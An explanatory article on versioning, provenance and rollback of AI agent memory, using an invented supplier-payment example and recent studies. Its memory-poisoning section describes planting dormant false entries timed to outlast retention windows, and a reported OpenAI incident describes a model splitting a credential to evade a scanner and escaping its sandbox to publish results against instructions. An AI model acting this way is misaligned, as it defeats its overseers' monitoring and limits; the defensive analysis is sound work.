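# Versioning, provenance and rollback of persistent agent memory

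## What does an AI agent remember, and how do errors build up there?

An AI agent is a program that gives a large language model tools, such as a mailbox or a code editor, and lets it work through a task over many steps. Persistent memory is information that an agent stores outside the model and reads again in later sessions. Versioning, provenance and rollback are record-keeping practices that let people see how that memory came to contain what it does, and return it to an earlier state when part of it turns out to be wrong. Programmers have managed source code this way for decades, but agent memory is harder to manage, mainly because the agent writes most of it, acts on what it wrote, and then records the results.

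Errors that build up slowly are hard to correct. If an agent has worked from a wrong note for half a year, it may be too late to undo the effects by the time someone finds the note. Developers who release AI systems in stages, and correct the faults that use reveals, need to be able to undo such effects fairly often.

### Weights, context and memory

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They hold its general knowledge, such as English or accounting, and normally stay fixed while an agent works. The context window is the text the model can read at one time, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and tool results. A new session starts without the previous session's context. According to Anthropic's documentation, its programming agent, Claude Code, carries knowledge from one session to the next in instruction files that the user writes and notes that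 the model, Claude, writes. Claude Code loads both at the start of the next conversation as context, not as settings that the software enforces.

An entry in persistent memory (a stored item such as a fact, note, file or procedure) generally has no effect until a program copies it into the model's context window. It can then influence the model like any other text there.

Products differ a good deal in what they store. The rawest material is the record, which is a conversation transcript or a log of everything the agent did on a task. An agent may extract single facts from records ("the user is vegetarian"). It may also use facts and records to write a summary, a profile of a person or company, or a procedure for similar jobs. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) separate evidence, extracted facts and abstractions in much the same way in their survey, *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM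 Agents*. They note that facts and abstractions are compact but may lose context and pass on extraction errors.

### The memory loop

An agent with persistent memory goes round the same circuit for every task.

1. A task arrives: a request from a user, an email, a scheduled job.
2. Software searches the store for entries that bear on it. A common method converts the task and each stored case into a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, then picks the few cases whose numbers lie closest. Small stores can skip the search and load everything.
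3. The software puts those entries into the context window beside the new material. The model receives all of it as text. Unless someone has attached a date and a source, nothing distinguishes a guess from last spring from this morning's invoice.
4. The model reasons and acts. It answers, books, pays, edits.
5. The agent writes to the store: a record of what it did, perhaps a new fact, perhaps a fresh version of an old summary. The next task then starts from the changed store.

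The fifth step needs no human, so the model writes most of what a store contains. The best counts come from ChatGPT users who donated their data to researchers. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries and found that only 4% followed a user's request to remember something. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share, 4.64%, in 7,051 entries from India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Both teams searched for trigger words such as "remember", so they will have missed requests worded differently, though probably too few to change the overall result. Even when the user did ask, the stored text was the message that the model sent to its memory tool.

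These figures seem inconsistent with OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, which describes the older "saved memories" as relying on strong cues such as an instruction to remember. The newer system, also called Dreaming, relies on such cues even less. It uses a background process to synthesize memory from many conversations.

When a model faithfully records what the user said, as it often does, it matters little that the model wrote the entry. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT. But a grounded entry can still misstate how broadly the user's statement applies. Zaman and Hoque give examples in which a passing question about symptoms became a lasting trait, such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough". They do not count how often this happens. The example that follows shows the same mistake, which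 is easy to make when compressing a conversation into one line.

### Supplier A: an invented example

On 3 March a company's purchasing agent reads an email in which Supplier A allows 60 days to pay for one order. The agent stores the entry "Supplier A's terms are 60 days", although the standing terms are 30 days. It then copies the 60-day figure into its monthly summary, later into a supplier profile, and then into a payment procedure that schedules every Supplier A invoice for day 60. Someone finds the mistake on 30 August, 180 days after the first write. By then four entries contain the wrong figure, and only the oldest came directly from the email.

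Nobody lied, and the model did not make up a number. It dropped the words "for this order".

The vocabulary of memory repair is easiest to learn on this case:

- A *write log* is a record, in order, of every change to memory, with its time and author. The company's log would have a line for 3 March, with the purchasing agent as author.
- A *version* is the state of an entry, or of the whole store, after a given change.
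- A *snapshot* is a saved copy of the whole memory at one moment, for example at midnight on 2 March.
- A *memory diff* displays what changed between two versions: additions, alterations, removals. A diff of the store before and after the email would contain the new line about 60 days.
- *Provenance* is the record of where an entry came from: its source, writer, session and time. Good provenance here would lead back to the email, where a reader could see the missing words.
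- *Rollback* means returning an entry, or the whole memory, to an earlier version. The version that someone picks as the target is the *restore point*.

The summary, the profile and the procedure are *derived entries*, which the agent wrote using other entries. The graph linking them to those entries is their *lineage*. The 180 days are the *detection delay*. Rolling the whole store back to 2 March would remove the error but also six months of accurate notes about everyone else. *Selective repair* avoids that loss by removing or correcting only the wrong entries, but someone has to know which ones are wrong.

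Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* already offers developers an audit log that identifies the agent and session behind each memory, and a way to roll back to an earlier version. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works on agents with lasting state and found more research on accumulating and retrieving that state than on governing or recovering it.

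### Do stored errors spread to later tasks?

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly with three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks), one planned a car's path (2,000 tasks), and one classified network attacks (1,200 tasks). Before each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past cases to use as examples.

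After each task, a rule π decided whether the new case went into memory. With q for the task and e for what the agent did, π(q, e) = 1 means "store it" and π(q, e) = 0 means "discard it". The researchers gave each agent the same starting memory of 100 or 180 cases and varied the rule. The scores are percentages of tasks done correctly:

| Rule for storing new cases | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
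|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Store everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Store what passes a check against the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

The driving agent that stored everything finished with 2,125 cases and drove worse than the one that kept its original 180. The researchers attribute this to what they call experience-following. The more a retrieved case resembles the current task, the more closely the agent copies the old output, which helps when that output was right.

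The table alone doesn't separate the effect of wrong entries from the effect of having more or different entries. So Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent under each rule with a corrected version, which retrieved the same past cases but with the true path in place of the path the agent had produced. The corrected version did better from the start. Its lead grew with more tasks under "store everything" and under the language model's approval, as one would expect if errors lead to later errors. Under the strict check the lead disappeared, and after about 2,000 tasks the uncorrected agent was ahead.

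This is good evidence that errors spread, but it is weaker on how fast they would spread today. Most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the choice of rule hardly mattered on the network task. The strict check also relied on an answer key, which the purchasing agent does not have. That agent would realistically have to rely on the language model's approval, which did worse than storing nothing on the driving task.

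In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement at turn 3 of 144 conversations, each 15 turns long, and compared the next 12 turns with those of a clean copy. With one of their two models, the planted error raised the share of ordinary answers containing it by 58 percentage points after one turn, but by only 4 points after twelve. The error left the memory more slowly than it left ordinary answers, and direct questions could still bring it out after it had gone from those answers. It gradually disappeared when the system rewrote one running memory every turn, but stayed when the system kept each exchange as a separate entry.

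The models were small and a third model played the user, so results over twelve turns may not hold over 180 days. The result still suggests that memory errors can go undetected. An agent can go weeks without a question about Supplier A's terms, and correct behavior in those weeks doesn't show that the entry is sound.

Errors may also return through the agent's own past actions. By August the purchasing agent has a history of paying Supplier A on day 60. If someone deletes the original entry and asks the agent to infer the supplier's terms from past payments, it may well arrive at 60 again. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use the term "error reproduction" for this process, in which a faulty rule shapes the agent's actions and the agent then derives the same rule from records of those actions. Their direct evidence is a set of associations between earlier and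 later rules, which does not establish causation. They also ran a controlled comparison on a related question, whether agents should keep the rules they write or discard them after each task. Agents that discarded their rules did better in all four settings, by 28 percentage points in one (54.7% success against 26.7%) and by about 3 in another.

### Four kinds of error

Wrong entries come about in different ways, and the difference decides what a rollback can do for them.

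The Supplier A error starts with a *single bad write*. The store was correct before that write, so a clean version exists if anyone kept it. One such write can do a lot of harm. *StateWise* (2026) compared 150 cases in which only one memory record differed. On one of the study's two main measures, agents scored 80.7% with the correct record and 45.3% with the record missing. A corrupted record was, on average, slightly worse than a missing one.

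*Repeated small distortions* build up with no single moment when the memory goes wrong. Each time a model rewrites its notes, it may drop a condition or merge two lessons, and every diff looks harmless. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this on 19 abstract puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. They gave the model correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons in one pass over all the solutions, it still solved 100%. The solutions were correct in both cases, so the rewriting caused the drop.

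This also happens with stronger models. In a longer test where agents managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, but stayed above the 40% it scored without memory. Rewriting memory doesn't reliably remove old mistakes either. Claims that are already wrong can persist from one rewrite to the next, which *KEEPER* (2026) calls "self-consistency bias".

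An *outdated fact* was true when the agent stored it. OpenAI's example is a user who asks for dinner suggestions in Singapore, flies home, and later gets Singapore restaurants again. Provenance doesn't help detect the error, because the source was accurate, and rollback makes it worse, because older versions are more out of date. A new entry should replace the outdated one, which is kept as history. Anthropic's *Dreams* warns developers that stale entries, duplicates and contradictions pile up in a memory store over many sessions.

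Nguyen and colleagues caution against resolving every conflict in favor of the newest statement. A new statement may replace the old one or correct a mistake, or both may be true in different contexts. For Supplier A, both are true, because 60 days applies to one order and 30 days to the rest. Keeping only the newest statement would have overwritten the correct 30 with 60.

*Memory poisoning* is the deliberate planting of false or harmful entries. If a fraudster had sent the email of 3 March, the write log would look the same, with the purchasing agent as author. But an attacker chooses the wording, may forge the apparent source, and can try to plant an entry that has no effect until a large invoice arrives. As Ding and colleagues note, such an entry can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended, when filtering the current prompt no longer helps. Once discovered, it also takes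 more work to deal with than an honest mistake, because everything else the agent stored from the same sender is now suspect.

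## What does the case for iterative deployment require of agent memory?

Developers can't realistically catch all of these errors before release. Iterative deployment accounts for this by having developers release a system in stages, watch what goes wrong in use, and correct it before releasing more widely. OpenAI has argued for this approach since at least 2023, and its texts show which assumptions about faults the approach depends on.

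### The argument for releasing in stages

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) makes a case for iterative deployment on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's reasoning is roughly that planning in a vacuum is hard, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. A developer learns more by running weaker systems in the real world, while mistakes still do little damage, and applying each lesson to the next system. The developer then seldom faces a "one shot to get it right" situation with a powerful system. OpenAI added that it would change course if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

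Iterative deployment works best if each system resembles the one before it. OpenAI makes that assumption explicit in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025. It once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, but now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. However, it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

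Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the 2025 text tips the company toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A slow fault would rarely produce such evidence. For example, the purchasing agent's wrong note about Supplier A posed no immediate danger to anyone on any given day in April.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full round of iterative deployment. A limited group inside the company used a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model did things that OpenAI's tests had not covered. In one case it split an access credential into fragments so that a security scanner would not recognize it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of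 actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

This is decent evidence that the loop works for faults that show up within hours or days, but much weaker evidence that it works for faults that take longer to appear. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention since restoring access, but it had restored access only several weeks earlier.

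One of the incidents also resembles a memory problem. OpenAI had instructed the model to post some results only to the company's internal chat, but the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in) and published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The results described a better way to train a small language model, which was relevant to a public contest. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Closing the post did not remove its influence on that work. Nobody seems to have been harmed, and the citations made the influence easy to trace, but an agent's summary might not cite the notes it was based on.

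OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing something concerning. The target doesn't count the time a fault goes unnoticed before that. The system would probably never flag "60 days" written in a supplier note.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

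In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known objection to learning by trial and error, which is that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. He and Nate Soares develop the point in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They define "Before" as the period when people can survive an AI's failures and learn from them, and "After" as the period when they can't. They argue that people can apply lessons from Before to After only by relying on a theory of how AI minds change in between, and that this theory isn't really tested until an AI has a genuine opportunity to betray them.

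Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano accepts that the first critical try has to succeed, but argues that people can learn from experiments and failures before it. He also concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), so they won't be forced to solve it until it is too late.

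For agent memory, the concession matters more than the disagreement. A wrong note about payment terms won't cause a catastrophe, and developers will get many chances to fix most memory errors. But a purchasing agent can save its company money while its memory store contains dozens of false entries, so commercial success gives people little reason to look for them.

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) bears more directly on slow faults. Its example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly but caused harm that only a large test lasting decades would have revealed. In effect, the public became that test. Wentworth also describes a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages. The developers let the software fail silently, and customers are no better off. Something similar could easily happen with Supplier A. If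 the supplier complains about a late payment, a clerk might pay that invoice by hand, which would resolve the complaint but leave the memory entry in place. The agent would then schedule the next invoice for day 60 as well.

A fault can also build up slowly and then leave no chance for a second attempt. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes the Mars Observer, a space probe that flew for 330 days before losing contact. According to the best available reconstruction, fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve during the flight and collected in the feed lines, then exploded when the engine restarted. A poisoned memory entry that has no effect until a large invoice arrives is dangerous in much the same way.

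People can inspect an agent's memory store whenever they like, which they can't do with a space probe. They can also speed up some slow faults by planting a known error in a copy of the store, running six months of simulated invoices through the agent and timing how long reviewers take to notice. This answers part of Wentworth's worry, but the test doesn't cover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

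OpenAI no longer proposes to rely on correction alone. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

### What makes a memory error correctable?

Developers usually correct a deployed AI system by changing the model or the software around it. Persistent memory sits outside both. If a developer withdraws a faulty model and brings back the previous one, the store stays as it was, and the old model starts reading the faulty model's notes. Memory therefore needs a correction process of its own. For an error to be fully correctable, five conditions have to hold:

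1. **Someone discovers it.** A person or a program notices that something is wrong, perhaps because Supplier A keeps asking where its money is.
2. **Someone locates it.** Knowing that payments are late is a long way from knowing that a line written on 3 March is the cause.
3. **Someone traces what it influenced.** For Supplier A, that means the summary, the profile, the payment procedure and every payment the agent scheduled from them.
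4. **Someone removes it without losing sound entries.** That calls for selective repair.
5. **All of this happens before the effects become irreversible.** The company can pay a late fee. It may not be able to win back a supplier that has left, or recover money sent to a fraudster.

We can easily overestimate how often all five conditions will hold. If each held independently for nine errors in ten, all five would hold for only 59% of errors. In practice they aren't independent, because finding an error late makes nearly all the later conditions harder to meet. An error found the next morning has had little time to spread into other entries, and somebody may still remember the email.

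Restoring a saved old version, the usual sense of "rollback", satisfies only part of the condition about removal. Restoring the company's copy from 2 March would remove the mistake, but it would also remove every sound note written since. Nobody would learn from the copy alone that there was a problem. Someone who already suspected the supplier terms could check them by comparing the copy with today's store, but anyone else would get a list of six months of changes, most of them correct. The copy also doesn't show which later entries drew on the wrong one, and restoring it doesn't reverse any payments.

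Rollback may not remove errors that build up through repeated small distortions, because every version recent enough to be worth restoring may already be distorted.

### How long do old versions have to last?

Even that partial help disappears if the system has already deleted the version. Let D be the detection delay and R the retention window, counted from the moment a newer version replaces the old one. The last clean version is still there on the day of discovery only if

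D < R.

For Supplier A, D is 180 days. With a 30-day window, the oldest state anyone could restore on 30 August would be from 31 July, which already contains the error. With a 365-day window, the version from before 3 March would be kept until the following March. Products offer widely different windows.

In practice the margin has to be somewhat larger. If the system saves only weekly snapshots, the last clean one may be almost seven days older than the error. Old versions also keep expiring during the investigation, unless someone can suspend deletion. With weekly snapshots and a two-week investigation, a 180-day delay requires a window of about 201 days.

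An attacker who knows that a system keeps versions for 30 days can reverse the inequality by planting an entry that stays harmless for 31 days. By the time the entry causes harm, every remaining version will contain it.

### How many undiscovered errors does a store contain?

The detection delay also determines how many errors an agent is working with at any moment. Little's law, a result about queues that John Little proved in 1961, gives the average:

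L = λ × W

Here λ is the rate at which new errors arrive, W is the mean time before someone discovers one, and L is the average number still undiscovered. Suppose an agent writes two wrong entries a week and people find them after 90 days on average. Ninety days is about 12.9 weeks, so L = 2 × 12.9, or about 26. Halving either the detection delay or the rate of new errors would halve L.

The 26 counts original mistakes only. Supplier A's single mistake had turned into four wrong entries by August.

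The law assumes a steady state, in which the long-run error rate and mean delay are stable and errors are found as fast as new ones appear. A new store doesn't meet this assumption. If it starts clean and every error takes exactly 90 days to find, it will contain about 9 errors after a month and reach 26 only on day 90. A store also fails to meet the assumption if some errors are never found. If one in ten were never found, about ten permanent errors would accumulate every year, on top of those still awaiting discovery. Operators would have trouble noticing, because they can measure the delay only for errors they have found.

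When choosing a retention window, the longest plausible delays in finding errors matter more than the average delay. Suppose people find four in five errors after 10 days and the rest after 410. The mean is still 90 days and the store still contains about 26 undiscovered errors, but about 23 of them are now errors that take 410 days to find. A 180-day window, though twice the mean, would fail for all of these.

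### Does a faster release cycle help?

Frequent releases help once someone has found the fault. Suppose the software that writes memories tends to drop conditions such as "for this order", producing two wrong entries a week, and people take 90 days to notice. If releases come every 180 days, the fix waits another 90 days on average for the next release, and the fault will have produced about 51 wrong entries by then. With monthly releases, the average wait is 15 days and the total is about 30. Smaller releases also make it easier to work out which change caused the fault.

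A faster release cycle can do harm while a fault remains undiscovered. With monthly releases and a 90-day detection delay, about three more releases go out before anyone learns of the fault, each approved based on a record that only looks clean. If every error takes 90 days to detect, a 30-day trial stage will reveal none of the errors written during it, a 120-day stage will reveal a quarter, and a 360-day stage three quarters. More frequent releases may also introduce more faults. If they doubled the error rate to four a week while the delay stayed at 90 days, the average number of undiscovered errors would double to about 51.

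AI companies now argue over similar timing questions for whole models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". In November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which may lengthen, before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, citing Reuters. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days wholly inadequate. Developers can test a model deliberately during such a wait instead of relying only on ordinary use to reveal faults. But a fault that takes 180 days to surface in use, as Supplier A's did,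 would still be hidden after 90 days unless testing found it.

A company running a purchasing agent can ship fixes to the memory software every week and still wait much longer before giving the agent more authority, such as permission to pay large invoices without approval. That wait should be longer than the agent's slower errors usually take to come to light.

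## How are memories versioned and restored?

Someone who finds a wrong entry can go back only to a state that the memory software kept. Suppose the purchasing agent's store already contained "Supplier A's terms are 30 days" when the email about 60 days arrived on 3 March. What happens to the old entry depends on the design:

| Design | What happens to "30 days" | How to get it back |
|---|---|---|
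| Overwriting | The new text replaces it | From a backup, if there is one |
| Append-only log | It stays in the log, with a later line about 60 days | Rebuild the store from the log, stopping at 2 March |
| A version per entry | It becomes version 1, and "60 days" becomes version 2 | Make version 1 current again |
| Whole-store snapshots | It stays in every snapshot from before the write | Load one of those snapshots |
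| Git-style files | It stays in the file's history | Undo the change, or open an earlier state |

Many real systems combine two or three of these.

### What does keeping the old value buy?

Overwriting old values keeps the store small but makes mistakes permanent. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) tested how much difference keeping the old values makes. In 140 simulated cases, a wrong update changed the recorded location of a household object, and a later message retracted the update without repeating the old location, as people often do when they correct each other ("no, 60 days was a mistake"). The paper's system, P-Mem, keeps replaced values, and it recovered the old location in every case where it had stored the wrong one, but in none when it was set to discard replaced values.

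Keeping old facts wasn't enough to restore them, though. Graphiti, a memory system that marks old facts as expired instead of deleting them, also recovered nothing, because it has no operation that reopens an expired fact. P-Mem links each value to the one it replaced, so each undo follows the link back one step.

Git, the tool most programmers use to manage source code, offers more operations than the simpler designs. Each saved change, or commit, has an author, a message and a link to the commit before it. A branch is a parallel line of history, where an agent could try out a rewritten payment procedure without changing the main store. A merge combines two branches. Letta's *MemFS* keeps an agent's memory in a Git repository, and MatrixOrigin's *Memoria* offers Git-style branches and merges on top of a database.

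Merging can expose contradictions. *GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, Abhishek H S and Krishnan, 2026) planted five contradictory lessons in the memories of two agents and merged them. Git reported all five as conflicts, whereas simply joining the two sets of notes kept every contradiction without a warning. This works only if the agents keep one file per topic. If one agent writes "30 days" and another writes "60 days" in differently named files, Git merges them without reporting a conflict. *Git Context Controller* (2025) instead merges by writing a new summary of both branches, which adds another rewriting step that can distort a memory.

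Shekar and colleagues compared Git with a plain text file, a graph and a semantic search index for storing agent memory. None of the four reliably beat having no memory on new problems, though the models tested were fairly small. The argument for Git is that it makes memory easier to audit. In their test, each write took about 15 milliseconds and each read about 48.

### Replaying a log or loading a snapshot

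A log stores each change once, and restoring an old state means applying the changes again from the beginning. A snapshot takes more space but is ready to load. If a store starts empty and gains n entries of size c, the log takes up n × c. A full snapshot after every write takes up

c × (1 + 2 + … + n) = c × n(n + 1)/2.

If the purchasing agent writes 20 one-kilobyte entries a day and deletes nothing, it makes 3,600 writes in 180 days. The log of those writes takes 3.6 megabytes, while full snapshots after every write take about 6.5 gigabytes, a total that would quadruple if the period doubled. Keeping one snapshot a day plus the log takes about 330 megabytes, and restoring any moment then requires loading one snapshot and replaying at most 19 writes. Memoria's database reduces storage further with copy-on-write, where a new snapshot shares all unchanged data with the previous one.

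Any of these is practical for one agent, but a provider that kept 6.5 gigabytes for each of a million agents would need 6.5 petabytes. This may be one reason services delete old versions.

Reapplying stored text is fast, but searching the whole log each time the agent needs a current value is less efficient. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) reports that such a search took about 4 milliseconds after a million updates, while looking up the value by its key took less than a thousandth of a millisecond. Systems built on logs therefore usually keep a copy of the current state. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for long-running agents, never edits or deletes its records in normal operation, but by default it replays only the last 30 days of them into quick-access tables when it starts.

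If replay has to call the model again, it is slow, and it is unreliable because the model can answer the same request differently. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that avoids this by logging every model and tool response with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the request. During replay, ActiveGraph returns the recorded response for any request with a matching hash. One demonstration run made 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and an exact replay needs no new ones.

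Saving only the values that a change will touch takes less storage than a full snapshot. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a timeout setting that goes from 30 to 60 seconds. To undo the change, the software needs the old value and a record of whether the setting existed at all, because if it didn't, the right undo is to delete it. In the study, a model wrote changes to an agent's settings and tools, each with its own undo instructions. Of 478 useful changes, 197 failed the undo test. Most of those failures came from the small set of undo operations available. A solver could reverse 48 of the 197 with the original set and 191 with a larger one. The study concerned an agent's configuration, but Graphiti's missing "reopen" operation is much the same problem in memory.

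### How ChronoMem saves and restores

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, combine a log with snapshots in a system built on Google's open-source Agent Development Kit. Each time the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem does the following:

1. It appends the change to the log as an event, with a sequence number and a time.
2. It saves a snapshot of the whole memory as a new version, with a short description of what changed.
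3. It moves a pointer, HEAD, to the new version. The agent always reads the version that HEAD points to.

These steps form one database transaction, so either all of them take effect or none does. A crash halfway through can't leave a new event without its snapshot.

A rollback runs in the other direction:

1. ChronoMem loads the snapshot of the chosen version.
2. It replaces the current memory with that snapshot.
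3. It moves HEAD back to the chosen version.
4. It truncates the history, which means deleting every later version.
5. Once the transaction is complete, it updates the search index, if the agent uses one.

Truncation keeps the version history linear, which makes it simple to manage but hard to investigate. If the company rolled back to 2 March, it would lose every version from 3 March to 30 August. An investigator could no longer open the store as it stood on 14 June to see why the agent had scheduled a payment, or compare versions to find when the wrong figure reached the supplier profile. If 2 March turned out to be the wrong restore point, there would be no later version to restore. The published algorithm has no step that deletes events from the log, so the individual writes may survive, but the company would have to rebuild each later state from them.

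The obvious precaution is to copy everything before rolling back. ActiveGraph builds this in with its "fork", which copies the log up to a chosen event and continues from there, leaving the original intact. Git offers both "reset", which moves a branch back, and "revert", which adds a commit that cancels an old one and keeps both on record. Su and colleagues leave branching for future work.

The index update in step 5 is "best-effort", so the rollback counts as complete even if the update fails. A search index often runs as a separate service, which a transaction in the local database can't cover. If ChronoMem waited for the index, an outage there could block the rollback. Until the update succeeds, a search may still find entries from June even though the store is back at 2 March. The update is safe to repeat, so the operator can keep retrying it, and should probably keep the agent from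 working until it succeeds.

Even brief mismatches between stores affect what an agent reads. In *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory*, Qiu and Chen (2026) sent about 20 reads a second to Cognee, an agent-memory service, while it was updating. Without a lock to keep reads and updates apart, 199 of 12,010 reads returned conflicting evidence, such as a claim from one revision with source text from another. When the updates came in bursts, the number was 284. Adding the lock eliminated the conflicts. These were ordinary updates that finished normally, so a failed index update after a rollback could do more damage.

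### Why undoing one key can leave a mixed state

Restoring a single entry looks like the gentler option, but one update often changes several entries. Suppose the purchasing agent had changed the supplier's terms and the payment procedure in the same update, and someone then undid only the terms:

| State of the store | Supplier A's terms | Payment procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 30 days | Pay on day 30 |
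| After the update | 60 days | Pay on day 60 |
| After undoing only the terms | 30 days | Pay on day 60 |
| After undoing the whole update | 30 days | Pay on day 30 |

The third row is a mixed state that the store was never in before, and its two entries contradict each other. An agent could answer correctly about the terms and still pay late.

*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang et al., 2026) never deletes a version of a memory. It gives each entry a key, such as "Supplier A's terms", and keeps a map A from every key to the version currently in force. Before an update, it saves a copy of the map, A₀. If the update goes wrong, MemTxn restores all of A₀ in one transaction, marks the displaced versions as rolled back, and reopens the database to check that A = A₀ and that every key leads to an existing version. Because it restores the whole map, it doesn't have to identify which keys the faulty update touched.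 The saved map contains pointers instead of text, so it is much smaller than a full snapshot.

Cui and colleagues tested recovery by damaging 68 stored conversation histories in four ways, for 272 runs. In the hardest setting, the damage affected 16 of each store's 64 active keys. MemTxn restored the complete earlier map every time, as did a comparison system that had a list of the damaged keys. A system that reverted a single key failed in all 136 runs where an update had been only partly applied or the event record no longer matched the store.

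MemTxn's clean result applies to a narrow problem. Something outside MemTxn has to detect the fault and start the recovery. The tests didn't include simultaneous or repeated faults, a damaged recovery record or a lost disk. MemTxn checks that a new value appears in the source it cites, but it can't establish that the source is right.

It also suits faults that someone catches quickly. A₀ covers every key, so restoring the 3 March map on 30 August would return the whole store to its state six months earlier, just as a snapshot would. The database was also working correctly on 3 March and stored "60 days" exactly as the agent wrote it.

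### How do agents behave after a rollback?

A restored store is useful only if the agent then acts on it. Su and colleagues tested this with LoCoMo, a set of very long conversations with questions about them. They first fed each agent the whole conversation, then asked it in ordinary language to go back to an earlier point, and then asked questions whose right answers depended on that point. ChronoMem had three competitors:

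- **Instruction only:** the model got the request to go back, but its memory stayed as it was.
- **Full history:** the model got the entire conversation and an instruction to answer as if the later part had never happened.
- **Retrieval only:** the software searched for relevant old entries and gave the model those, without restoring a version.

The scores are F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer:

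| Model | Instruction only | Full history | Retrieval only | ChronoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3% | 19.3% | 28.9% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.8% | 20.6% | 27.1% | 38.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 13.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% |

On a second benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, ChronoMem answered 44.6% to 55.1% of questions correctly, against 31.0% to 35.5% for retrieval alone. It also wrote better summaries of the earlier state. Every method did badly on those summaries, though, and ChronoMem's F1 was between 7% and 14% on the harder test.

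Telling the model to ignore what came later worked poorly. With the full history in front of it, the model has to find the cut-off, track which statements come after it, and leave those out of its answer even when they match the question best. A restored snapshot removes that task because it doesn't contain the later statements. The instruction-only agents did so much worse than the full-history ones that leaked information can't be the whole explanation, and they probably also failed to find the relevant passages.

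The absolute scores are low, partly because the models were small and partly because ChronoMem restored exactly the intended version for only about a fifth of the LoCoMo requests. A rollback to a version chosen by hand would probably do better. The study also lacks the most natural baseline, an agent that never saw the later conversation, so its results can't show how much of the gap a perfect rollback would close.

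### Which version counts as current?

Most changes to a memory are valid updates, as when a supplier changes its terms or a person moves house. A store that keeps old versions needs a rule for which version the agent should use.

One option is to keep every version active and have the model work out which is current. Qin and Lu found that this becomes less reliable as changes accumulate. After one change to a fact, a model reading the retrieved records gave the current value every time. After eight changes, it was right only 25% of the time, while P-Mem, which determines the current value whenever a new one arrives, stayed at 100%. The model nearly always had the right records, but they were out of order. When it received the same changes in order of arrival, it scored 94.3%, so even a plain log is far more useful if software sorts it before the model reads it.

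MemTxn uses a newest-wins rule. It groups entries that concern the same subject and relation, looks for conflicting values from different sources, and shows the model only

Resolve(C) = the entry q in C with the largest ν(q),

where C is the group of conflicting entries and ν(q) is the position of entry q in time. On a MemoryAgentBench test where later statements override earlier ones, this raised GPT-5.4's F1 from 32.3% with ordinary retrieval to 49.3%. Nearly all of the remaining difficulty was in questions that require chaining several facts, where it scored 14.7%, against 84.0% on single facts.

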